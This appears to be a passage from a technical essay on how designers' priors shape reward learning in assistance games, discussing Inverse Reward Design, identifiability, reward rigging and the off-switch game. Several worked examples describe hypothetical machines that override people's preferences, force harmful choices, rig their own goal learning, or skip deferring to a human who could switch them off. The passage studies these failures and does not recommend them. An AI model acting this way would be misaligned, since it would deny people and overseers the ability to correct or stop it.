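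These theorems assume that the observations are a random sample. In a real assistance game the person reacts to what the machine does, which breaks that assumption, so the machine's final belief may differ from what the theorems predict. It still cannot give any probability to a goal outside $\Theta$.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

One repair is to make the machine treat the reward function its designers gave it as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt and prefers it to stay off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that optimises her reward function as written may drive through lava, because the function doesn't penalise it.

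The repaired robot treats Alice's function as evidence about the one she intended. It assumes that she chose her weights $\tilde w$ because they lead to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If her true weights are $w$, the probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists the features the robot would collect on average in that environment if it followed $\tilde w$. That environment had no lava in it. A true reward function with a heavy penalty for lava therefore explains what Alice wrote just as well as one with no penalty, and the robot's belief about lava stays where the prior put it.

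A robot that maximised expected reward would act on the mean reward and ignore this uncertainty, so the researchers had their robot plan for the worst case. It samples reward functions from its posterior, scores each step of a route by the lowest reward any of them gives, and takes the route with the highest total. Some of the sampled functions penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

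In the first experiments, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but Alice hadn't thought about its weight. The harder experiments replaced that feature with a noisy list of 50 numbers for each type of terrain, including lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The robot still avoided the lava, much as it had with the indicator. In another version, a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, and the designer assigned rewards to the labels. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse in this version.

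The method therefore doesn't need a feature for lava, as long as its existing features distinguish lava from dirt. If the sensors recorded the two identically, every reward function in the space would give them the same score. Planning for the worst case would then not protect the robot from lava, because it helps only where the sampled reward functions disagree.

*Inverse Reward Design* concedes that its method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to some reasonable approximation of the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. A reward linear in those amounts must score yellow, which is red plus green, as the sum of its scores for red and green. If a person likes red ground and green ground but fears yellow ground, the set of possible rewards doesn't include their reward function, and making the robot more cautious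 won't add it.

Planning for the worst case also requires the designers to choose a zero point, which determines what the robot falls back on when it doesn't know what people want. Suppose one sampled reward function puts action A ahead of action B by 10, and another puts it behind by 1. If the designers make B the zero point, B scores 0 under both functions and A's worst score is $-1$, so the robot chooses B. If they make A the zero point, B's worst score is $-10$ and the robot chooses A. The paper's appendix compares several reference points. One is the robot's starting position, which makes it tend to stay put when it is very unsure. The average of the features the robot collects in the training environment worked best in the researchers' tests, probably because the training and test maps were so alike. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

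This kind of robot also avoids good surprises. The paper's example is a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. The paper proposes that later systems ask the designer questions when they are unsure.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A machine might also check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person is doing. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider someone who pushes a robot arm away from their body while it carries a cup. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm a little. An ordinary learner concludes that the person wants cups carried closer to the table.

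The researchers' robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed down. If $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ the gentlest equivalent and $k$ the number of dimensions of a push, the robot estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}.$$

This is the same $\beta$ that sets how noisy the modeled human is, but the robot now estimates it from each correction. A wasteful push gives a low $\hat\beta$, which suggests that the person meant something the robot has no feature for. The robot then changes its weights little or not at all.

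To calibrate the method, the researchers had 12 people each push the arm with a particular purpose, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature they were correcting. Twelve participants then taught the robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature it lacked. The cautious learner ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour in those two tasks than a learner that trusted every push ($p = 0.001$), though it still didn't learn the missing feature. There was no significant difference in the other two. The participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but they didn't find that it completed the task or understood them better.

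The 2020 paper applies the idea to whole demonstrations, with a joint belief over $\theta$ and $\beta$. When participants showed the robot how to keep coffee away from a laptop, which was one of its features, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the correct weights. When they kept the coffee away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of its features, its belief spread almost evenly over all 19 hypotheses at the lowest values of $\beta$. The researchers then changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred from one of those paths, with high confidence, that the person was worried about the laptop. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop didn't mislead it, and its confidence fell again when it combined all 12.

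Correlated features make the check hard to rely on, which Bobu and colleagues regard as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. A richer hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that explains the behaviour fairly well. The method also cannot distinguish a missing goal from a bad model of the person, since both make the person look erratic.

Once the robot has noticed a misfit, how it should respond is a separate decision. The paper suggests that a robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask, while one doing a task near a person might discard the correction and continue its predefined task. In the second case, a person whose wish lies outside $\Theta$ gets the behaviour the designers chose. Missing features can also affect whether a machine obeys a direct order.

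In the office-supplies game, a machine that estimates $\beta$ will find that $\beta = 0$ fits the refusals best, giving each one a probability of 1/4. It infers that the person acts at random and returns to its prior over $\theta$. It no longer becomes falsely certain that the person is indifferent, but it still makes a batch every day unless the designers have also programmed it to stop when no reward in its set fits the person's choices.

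### Asking about what the teaching missed

In recent work, the robot asks questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people teaching a task can attend to only a few things at once. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep it well clear of the stove but forget about the person standing nearby.

An earlier method by the same group sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected, and those that are irrelevant to the task. The new method uses these categories to rebuild the prior. It keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, makes the prior flat over the neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for the irrelevant ones. The robot then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair it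 expects to learn the most from.

In two simulated kitchen and desk scenes, the robot's reward model led to choices that were on average 13.0% better than the standard approach's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the rebuilt prior significantly improved the result after ten questions, and so did a short explanation of which feature to attend to. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though some participants disliked focusing on one feature and would rather have balanced several.

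The user study gave the robot the correct sorting of the features, which it wouldn't have in a real home. If the method wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards what the person taught. A language model estimates which features are irrelevant from a description of the task, so its estimate of what people care about enters the prior before the person answers any questions. Merker and colleagues also assume that a list of candidate features exists. The person's answers can correct the robot's belief about the weight of a listed feature, but they can't add a feature to the list.

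### What breadth costs

The natural advice is to keep the prior broad. Statisticians call this Cromwell's rule, which assigns zero probability only to what is logically impossible. The rule doesn't help designers think of a goal they have missed, but for a goal they have thought of, following it causes little delay. In the office-supplies game, a starting probability of one in a million instead of 1% delayed the right answer by only six refusals.

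A hypothesis space can be enormous and still leave out goals that people have. In the block-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, every goal is a plan of a house, so the space doesn't include a person's wish for the assistant to work on something else for an hour.

Adding features makes computation harder very quickly. With $d$ features and the three possible weights that Bobu and colleagues used, there are $3^d - 2^d$ distinct hypotheses. That gives 19 for three features, 58,025 for ten, and about 3.5 billion for twenty. For each hypothesis, the machine must predict how a person with that goal would behave, which usually means solving a planning problem. Researchers avoid listing every hypothesis by sampling or approximating. The 2018 method for physical corrections scales linearly with the number of features because it keeps a single best estimate of the weights, updated after each push,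 instead of a full probability distribution over them.

A richer space also needs more data, and more varied data. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may overfit to its latest observations if it keeps enlarging its space to explain them. They suggest it could move to a richer space only when its confidence is low under every hypothesis it has.

A broader set of possible rewards also creates a problem for a machine that plans for the worst case. The more reward functions the designers include, the more likely it is that any given action looks terrible under at least one of them. If $\Theta$ includes rewards that treat every item of stationery as a burden, the machine makes nothing, even for people who want staples.

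A machine that maximises expected reward avoids that paralysis, but its first actions depend on how far the designers widen the space of possible rewards. Suppose they add an unknown cost per item to the office-supplies game, with a uniform prior from 0 up to some maximum. Under a symmetric prior over $\theta$, the machine begins by making 50 of each if the mean cost is below 0.5, and otherwise makes nothing. It therefore starts by making nothing if the maximum is 2, which gives a mean of 1, and by making 50 of each if the maximum is 0.5, which gives a mean of 0.25. If the true cost is 1, the machine with a maximum of 0.5 never stops. Refusals raise its estimate of the cost, but the mean always stays below 0.5, so a batch always seems worth making.

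## When evidence overrides the prior and when it cannot

The best defence of assistance games is that enough evidence can outweigh a bad prior if the hypothesis space contains the person's true reward. The designers' prior then only delays learning that reward.

The delay can be short. In the drinks example, the odds of tea triple each time the person reaches for the kettle, so after $n$ such mornings

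$$\frac{P(\text{tea} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{data})} = 3^n \times \frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})}.$$

| Prior odds against tea | Mornings until tea is more likely than coffee | Mornings until the machine is 99% sure of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 13 | 17 |
| Tea has probability zero | Never | Never |

A tea drinker sometimes leaves the kettle alone, and in this model each such morning favours coffee by 7 to 1. Even so, the odds of tea grow on average by a factor of about 2.2 per morning. The machine therefore needs about 6 mornings to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against tea, and about 17 to overcome odds of a million to 1. If the designers were ten thousand times more confident in coffee, they would delay the correction by less than two weeks.

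### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Joseph Doob proved a general result of this kind in 1949. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on $\theta$, and no two values of $\theta$ give the same distribution. Then, with probability 1, the posterior converges to the true $\theta$, unless that $\theta$ belongs to some set to which the prior gives probability zero. If the hypothesis space is finite, the only exceptions are goals to which the designers gave zero probability. The theorem doesn't identify the exceptions in a continuous space, and they are negligible only in the sense that the designers' own prior gives them probability zero.

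David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that doesn't need independent observations. This matters for assistance games, because people react to what the machine does. The theorem compares two observers who watch the same events with different initial beliefs, $P$ and $Q$. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it, if $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, then $P$ gives probability 1 to

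$$\sup_{E}\,\bigl|P(E \mid \text{data}) - Q(E \mid \text{data})\bigr| \to 0,$$

where $E$ ranges over all future events. Absolute continuity means that $P$ rules out every event that $Q$ rules out. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the version that applies to two designers. If their priors give zero probability to exactly the same sets of parameters, their forecasts merge. The condition is hard to avoid, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that it is essentially necessary for merging.

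This condition is also easy to violate. If a person's $\theta$ is 0.6, their long-run share of paperclips is certain to be the share that $\theta = 0.6$ implies. But a uniform prior over $\theta$ gives probability zero to $\theta$ being exactly 0.6, and therefore to that exact share. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then doesn't guarantee that the machine's forecasts merge with the truth. In this simple model, the machine's belief still converges to 0.6, and its forecast of the next choice becomes accurate.

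The theorem also assumes a single stream of events, but two machines with different priors would act differently and so see different things. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two designers who both left tea out of the hypothesis space could come to agree perfectly. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs.

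### Losses in the meantime

Evidence builds up much more slowly when two goals predict similar behaviour. In the office-supplies game, suppose a noisily rational person with $\theta = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$ picks one paperclip or one staple each day. The machine considers only 0.6 and 0.4 as values of $\theta$, and its prior odds are 99 to 1 against 0.6. This person picks a paperclip 55% of the time, and someone with $\theta = 0.4$ would do so 45% of the time. The odds take about 230 days on average to become even.

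If the machine also makes a batch every day, it makes 90 staples a day for roughly the first 168 days, until its mean estimate passes 4/9. Each of those batches is worth 36 to the person instead of 54. The person loses about 3,000 in total, the value of 56 of the best batches, even though the evidence eventually overrides the prior.

An assistance game counts early losses most heavily because it discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the first 5 days carry 41% of the total weight, and the first 13 carry 75%. Some early actions also can't be undone. A machine that is 99% sure the person drinks coffee might give away their teapot on the first morning. It may learn within a week that the person drinks tea, but by then it can't get the teapot back.

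### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Doob's theorem requires different values of $\theta$ to produce different behaviour. Suppose instead that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ give every action the same probability in every situation. The two likelihoods are then equal, and they cancel:

$$\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(\theta_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \theta_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid \theta_2)} = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}.$$

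If two rewards predict the same behaviour and the designers set the odds between them at 99 to 1, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a lifetime of observation. Two observers with different priors may agree completely about what the person will do next but never agree about why. Methods that don't use Bayes' rule have the same limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same policy and the same distribution of behaviour, no estimator that uses only that behaviour can distinguish them.

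Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell recognised in 2000. A constant reward, for example, fits whatever a perfectly rational person does, because it makes every action optimal (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). The evidence doesn't determine which of these rewards is correct, so Ng and Russell's method broke the tie by choosing the one under which the person's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

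Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves a perfectly rational person's behaviour unchanged. A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, so their behaviour carries information about scale. But it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so the machine can't learn the scale unless it already knows $\beta$. The scale matters to a machine that averages over several possible people, though not to one that is sure of everything else.

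A less obvious change is potential shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The person gains the new state's potential, discounted by one step, and gives up the old one's. Over a long run of steps these terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state. Every plan from that state changes in value by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

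Cao and colleagues show that this leaves one free number for each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward for every state and action consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. In a house with 10 rooms and 4 possible actions in each, even a complete record of a noisily rational person's habits leaves 10 of the 40 numbers free. For any choice of how good it is to be in each room, exactly one reward function fits both that choice and the observed habits.

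*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis from finite to much more general state and action spaces. In a fixed environment, behaviour still identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in cases that never come up.

### When the difference matters

A machine doesn't need to know which of two rewards is right if it would act the same way under both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what various kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward and when that ambiguity is harmless. If the machine only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity is harmless for most kinds of data. The notable exception is comparisons in which the person always picks the better option. These show which of two outcomes the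 person prefers but not how strongly, and the machine needs to know how strongly when outcomes are uncertain.

Overriding the prior gets harder when the environment changes. Suppose a person takes the train from home to the office every morning. The office reward function gives 10 for time at the office and nothing for the ride, while the train reward function gives 9 for boarding the train and nothing for the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, so both functions predict the same commute. Shaping the office reward with a potential of 10 at the office and 0 at home gives exactly the train reward.

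Now suppose the railway reroutes the train to the airport, and a new footbridge makes the walk that used to lead back home lead to the office. A machine with the office reward sends the person on foot, while a machine with the train reward buys them a ticket to the airport. A machine that considers both rewards possible buys the ticket if the designers gave the train reward a prior above one half, no matter how much of the old commute it has watched.

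Shaping is harmless in a new environment if the machine keeps the full formula, including where each action leads, and the discount factor stays the same. The train reward causes trouble because it attaches the value of the old destination to boarding.

Defining the reward over outcomes creates another ambiguity. Suppose the train arrives on time nine days out of ten, and the person's choices depend only on the average value of the trip. That average is 9 if arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 0. It is also 9 if arriving on time is worth 0 and arriving late is worth 90. If every train starts running late, the trip is worth 0 under the first reward function and 90 under the second. Nobody would take the second function seriously, but only the prior rules it out.

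Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem about this. Some actions have outcomes whose probabilities differ in the new environment. For any values assigned to those actions, some reward function gives exactly those values there and still fits everything the machine could have learned in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action.

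A machine helping at home may change the environment just by being there. It is useful partly because it can do things the person couldn't do alone, so the behaviour it learned from contains no examples of the person choosing among those options.

### What varied environments recover

Seeing the same person in different surroundings can remove much of the ambiguity. If the machine had watched the commuter after the railway rerouted the train, it would have seen them start walking, which the train reward doesn't predict. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine a noisily rational person's reward up to an added constant, provided the effects of actions differ enough between them. Two different discount rates can also be enough. If the environments are too similar, the solution is still unique, but small errors in estimating the person's habits can produce large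 errors in the inferred reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as the choice of scale, remains no matter what the learner observes. Experimental ambiguity exists only because the learner hasn't seen the person act in the right environments, so observing the person in well-chosen ones can eliminate it.

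*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a procedure for a machine that can choose the tasks. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The machine adds a known bonus or penalty to every other state and watches whether the person stays. If they do, their reward for that state plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate each one to within 0.01.

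People rarely let a machine choose their tasks in this way. When it can't choose them, Amin and colleagues can't generally guarantee that it identifies the reward, since the same task might repeat forever. With $d$ features, their algorithm still makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, where a mistake is a task in which the person loses more than $\epsilon$ and then demonstrates what they wanted. The bound counts each mistake equally regardless of the size of the loss, so a ruined teapot counts the same as a slightly slow delivery.

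The machine may not need to identify the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of research on inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new settings if the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent.

It can also help to have people compare short fragments of behaviour instead of demonstrating whole tasks. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, if people make mistakes in exactly the way the noisily rational model assumes. These mistakes reveal how strongly people prefer one fragment to another, because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. If the mistakes followed another pattern, the machine could lose this information.

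The ambiguity can be worse when the players respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that recovering a player's exact reward can be impossible with one fixed pair of policies. The paper therefore aims for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses, but even that can be impossible with a fixed pair.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these recovery results assume that the machine knows how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the machine has to learn this too. They represent a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

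Every reward function fits every policy if we pair it with the right planner, because one allowed planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy $\pi$. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine that observes somebody's behaviour therefore learns nothing about what they want. Varying the environment doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already let the machine know exactly what the person would do in every state, and the problem remains.

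In the office-supplies game, a noisily rational person's choices between a paperclip and a staple depend only on the product $\beta(2\theta - 1)$. If we change the sign of $\beta$ and replace $\theta$ with $1-\theta$, that product stays the same. Someone who likes paperclips and usually picks what they like is therefore indistinguishable from someone who likes staples and usually picks the wrong thing. Suppose the designers use a symmetric prior over $\theta$ and independently give a 1% probability to $\beta$ being negative. That probability will still be 1% after any number of choices. Most designers implicitly set it to zero by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

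An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, in the form of a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour lets us compute the policy by applying $p$ to $R$. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

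- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with those rewards made negative.

The sensible pair of goals and planning method also has a negated version, in which the person wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want and always plans as if pursuing the opposite of their goals. Describing this version takes only two extra minus signs, so a simplicity prior can't reliably tell a person's goals from their opposites.

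Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a simplicity prior favours the absurd explanations. The argument is mostly qualitative, though, and complexity depends on the programming language. In a language built for the purpose, the sensible pair could have a name one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs, which seems fair. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

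Observing how the person reasons might help, but it would also require assumptions. In another of their examples, Alice calls at poker with a strong hand. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judged from his confident play that his hand is better. Her two possible reward functions are exact opposites here. Somebody could tell which is right from the steps of her reasoning, but only if they already knew what the symbols in those steps stood for.

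People often agree about what others want and which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope a small number will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

### A joint prior over goals and behaviour

This result underlies Armstrong's claim that a prior over preferences is of little use. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he argues that designers need a joint prior over reward functions and human policies. He regards such a prior as essentially the same as the assumptions needed to get around the Occam's razor result. He writes that saying people are biased and have an imperfect idea of their own reward function would be true but "massively underdefined".

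In an assistance game, the joint prior is the product of the prior over $\theta$ and the human model. Evidence changes the odds only between combinations of $\theta$ and human model that predict different behaviour, so the odds between combinations that predict the same behaviour stay as the designers set them.

In a follow-up post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant and recommends it to friends. They probably like it. But if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, and he sometimes cooks the dish himself, their enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that they do. The machine can't get this distinction from a prior over how much people like hot pot.

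Shah's reply, that an optimal player of an assistance game cannot rig its own learning, rests on a property called conservation of expected evidence. In the drinks example, the machine initially gives tea a probability of 0.2. It assigns a probability of 0.42 to the person reaching for the kettle, which would raise tea to 0.43, and 0.58 to the person leaving it alone, which would lower tea to 0.03. The weighted average is $0.42 \times 0.43 + 0.58 \times 0.03 \approx 0.2$, the same as before.

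*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that clarify when a machine can rig its learning. A learning process is unriggable if the machine's actions can't change the reward function it learns on average. It is uninfluenceable if the machine learns about a fact of its environment that its actions don't affect. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

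Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. If the child believes that the parents agree but doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and has a reason to ask the mother because banking is the easier goal to satisfy. The learning rule is the same in all three cases, so whether the child can rig it depends on the prior over environments.

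Conservation of expected evidence isn't enough, as a chess example from the same paper shows. A coin toss decides which side the machine will play, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the machine can choose to swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal is for the opponent to win. The two goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the machine now only has to lose, which is much easier.

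An assistance game rules out both kinds of manipulation because neither player can change $\theta$, so Shah is right about an optimal player of the game. But this guarantee holds only within the designers' model, which may not fit the person. A machine can still accidentally create evidence that misleads it. Suppose it hands the person the kettle every morning, but its model of the person doesn't account for the effect of doing so. Each time, the machine treats the kettle in the person's hand as 3 to 1 evidence that they want tea, and it soon starts making tea for someone who prefers coffee.

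In a harder case raised by Armstrong, a machine learns that people normally refuse heroin if asked beforehand but ask for more once somebody has given it to them. If the machine assumes that people know their own reward and act on it, it needs a reward function that explains both facts. One function that fits assigns heroin a negative reward unless somebody forces it on people, in which case the reward is positive. A machine that accepts this function may force heroin on people to maximise the reward it inferred, without rigging anything.

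Shah didn't dispute this. He answered that he had only been discussing rigging relative to a fixed prior over rewards, and that designers of an assistance game have to be careful with the prior and the updating rule. He was not claiming that writing down an assistance game makes a machine safe. Armstrong added a note to his post saying he had misunderstood Shah's point.

Giving such a strange reward function a low prior may not protect the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can leave someone alone or override their preferences. Suppose leaving them alone is worth 10 whichever reward function is right. Overriding their preferences is worth 9 under the ordinary reward function and 200 under the strange one, which has a prior of 1%. The expected value of overriding is $0.99 \times 9 + 0.01 \times 200 = 10.91$, so the machine overrides their preferences.

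## How the prior decides whether the machine defers

In the last calculation, the machine chose between leaving someone alone and overriding their preferences. Suppose it could first ask and learn for certain which reward function is right. It would then override their preferences only in the one case in a hundred where the strange function is true, and its expected value would be $0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 200 = 11.90$. That is 0.99 more than the expected value of acting at once, so the machine should ask if asking reduces the reward by less than 0.99. Proponents of assistance games hope that uncertainty about the reward will generally give machines a reason to consult people and let people stop them, but the strength of that reason depends on the prior.

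### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small assistance game in which a robot can avoid correction. The robot has a plan worth $u$ to a human. The human knows $u$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, which yields $u$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

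A rational human allows the plan if $u$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields $\max(u, 0)$. Without waiting, the robot can expect the larger of $\mathbb{E}[u]$ and 0. The gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

The robot's gain from deferring to the human is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, even if it is very confident that the plan is good. A robot whose prior rules out harm gains nothing by deferring.

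The result also requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence about $u$. If the robot assumes the off switch is pressed at random, waiting gives it a mixture of $u$ and 0. It does at least as well by picking the better of the two itself.

Asking is free in this game, but in practice it takes time and interrupts people. Suppose it costs 0.01, and compare two robots whose priors over $u$ are both normal with mean 1. For a normal prior with a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is

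$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\bigl[1 - \Phi(\mu/\sigma)\bigr],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability that the plan does harm | Gain from deferring | Robot's choice if asking costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Asks |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | Acts |

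Both robots' priors give the plan an expected value of 1 and differ only in their standard deviation. A robot asks the person first if its standard deviation is above about 0.58, and otherwise goes ahead. If the plan would leave this particular person worse off by 1, the first robot asks, the person stops it, and the loss is 0.01. The second robot goes ahead and the person loses 1. The designers wrote no rule about when to consult people, but their choice of standard deviation determined whether each robot did.

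Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test how large the spread should be with a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how $u$ varies across customers, and the robot gets a noisy indication of what this customer wants. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but it also makes the robot worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose among. The robot produces the most value when its spread equals that of the correct posterior.

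The advice to designers is therefore to describe their uncertainty accurately. In the example, that means knowing how customers differ. The robot will be too confident about the preferences of a customer unlike anyone in the market research, and so less likely to ask.

### People who make mistakes

A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that a robot has less reason to defer to someone who often chooses badly. Let $\pi(u)$ be the probability that the human allows a plan worth $u$. For a normal prior, they prove that

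$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to $u$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

Suppose the person is noisily rational and allows the plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta u})$, with $\beta = 1$. The robot whose prior has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 now expects to lose about 0.125 by deferring, so it acts without asking, even if asking carries no penalty. With a standard deviation of 2, it expects to gain about 0.21 by deferring, so it waits. A robot that is certain of $u$ defers only to someone who never makes a mistake.

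Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how few mistakes it takes when the robot is confident. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. His prior over what the booking is worth to her is uniform from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. Now let her answer be misleading with probability $\epsilon$, because the line is bad or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

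$$0.9\,(1-\epsilon) \times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

and Rob books without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

The threshold depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$, so Rob asks unless Alice's answers are wrong more than about 31% of the time. Raising every possible value of the booking by 30 lowers that threshold to about 1.2%.

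In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to give a wrong answer when the stakes are high as when they are low. A noisily rational Alice would make most of her mistakes when the stakes are low. If $\beta = 0.5$, she answers wrongly about 2.8% of the time, more than twice Neth's threshold, but with the first prior Rob still gains about 0.44 by asking. The frequency of mistakes therefore matters less than how harmful they are. But people who lie about their preferences for strategic reasons may well do so when the stakes are high, in which case Neth's example is more realistic.

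Rob values information in all of these cases, but he can still prefer not to defer, because deferring means doing what Alice's answer indicates, whatever he then believes. If 2% of answers are misleading and he can decide for himself after hearing hers, he books the hotel even when she appears to refuse. He was so sure she would like the hotel that he thinks her refusal is more likely than usual to be a mistake.

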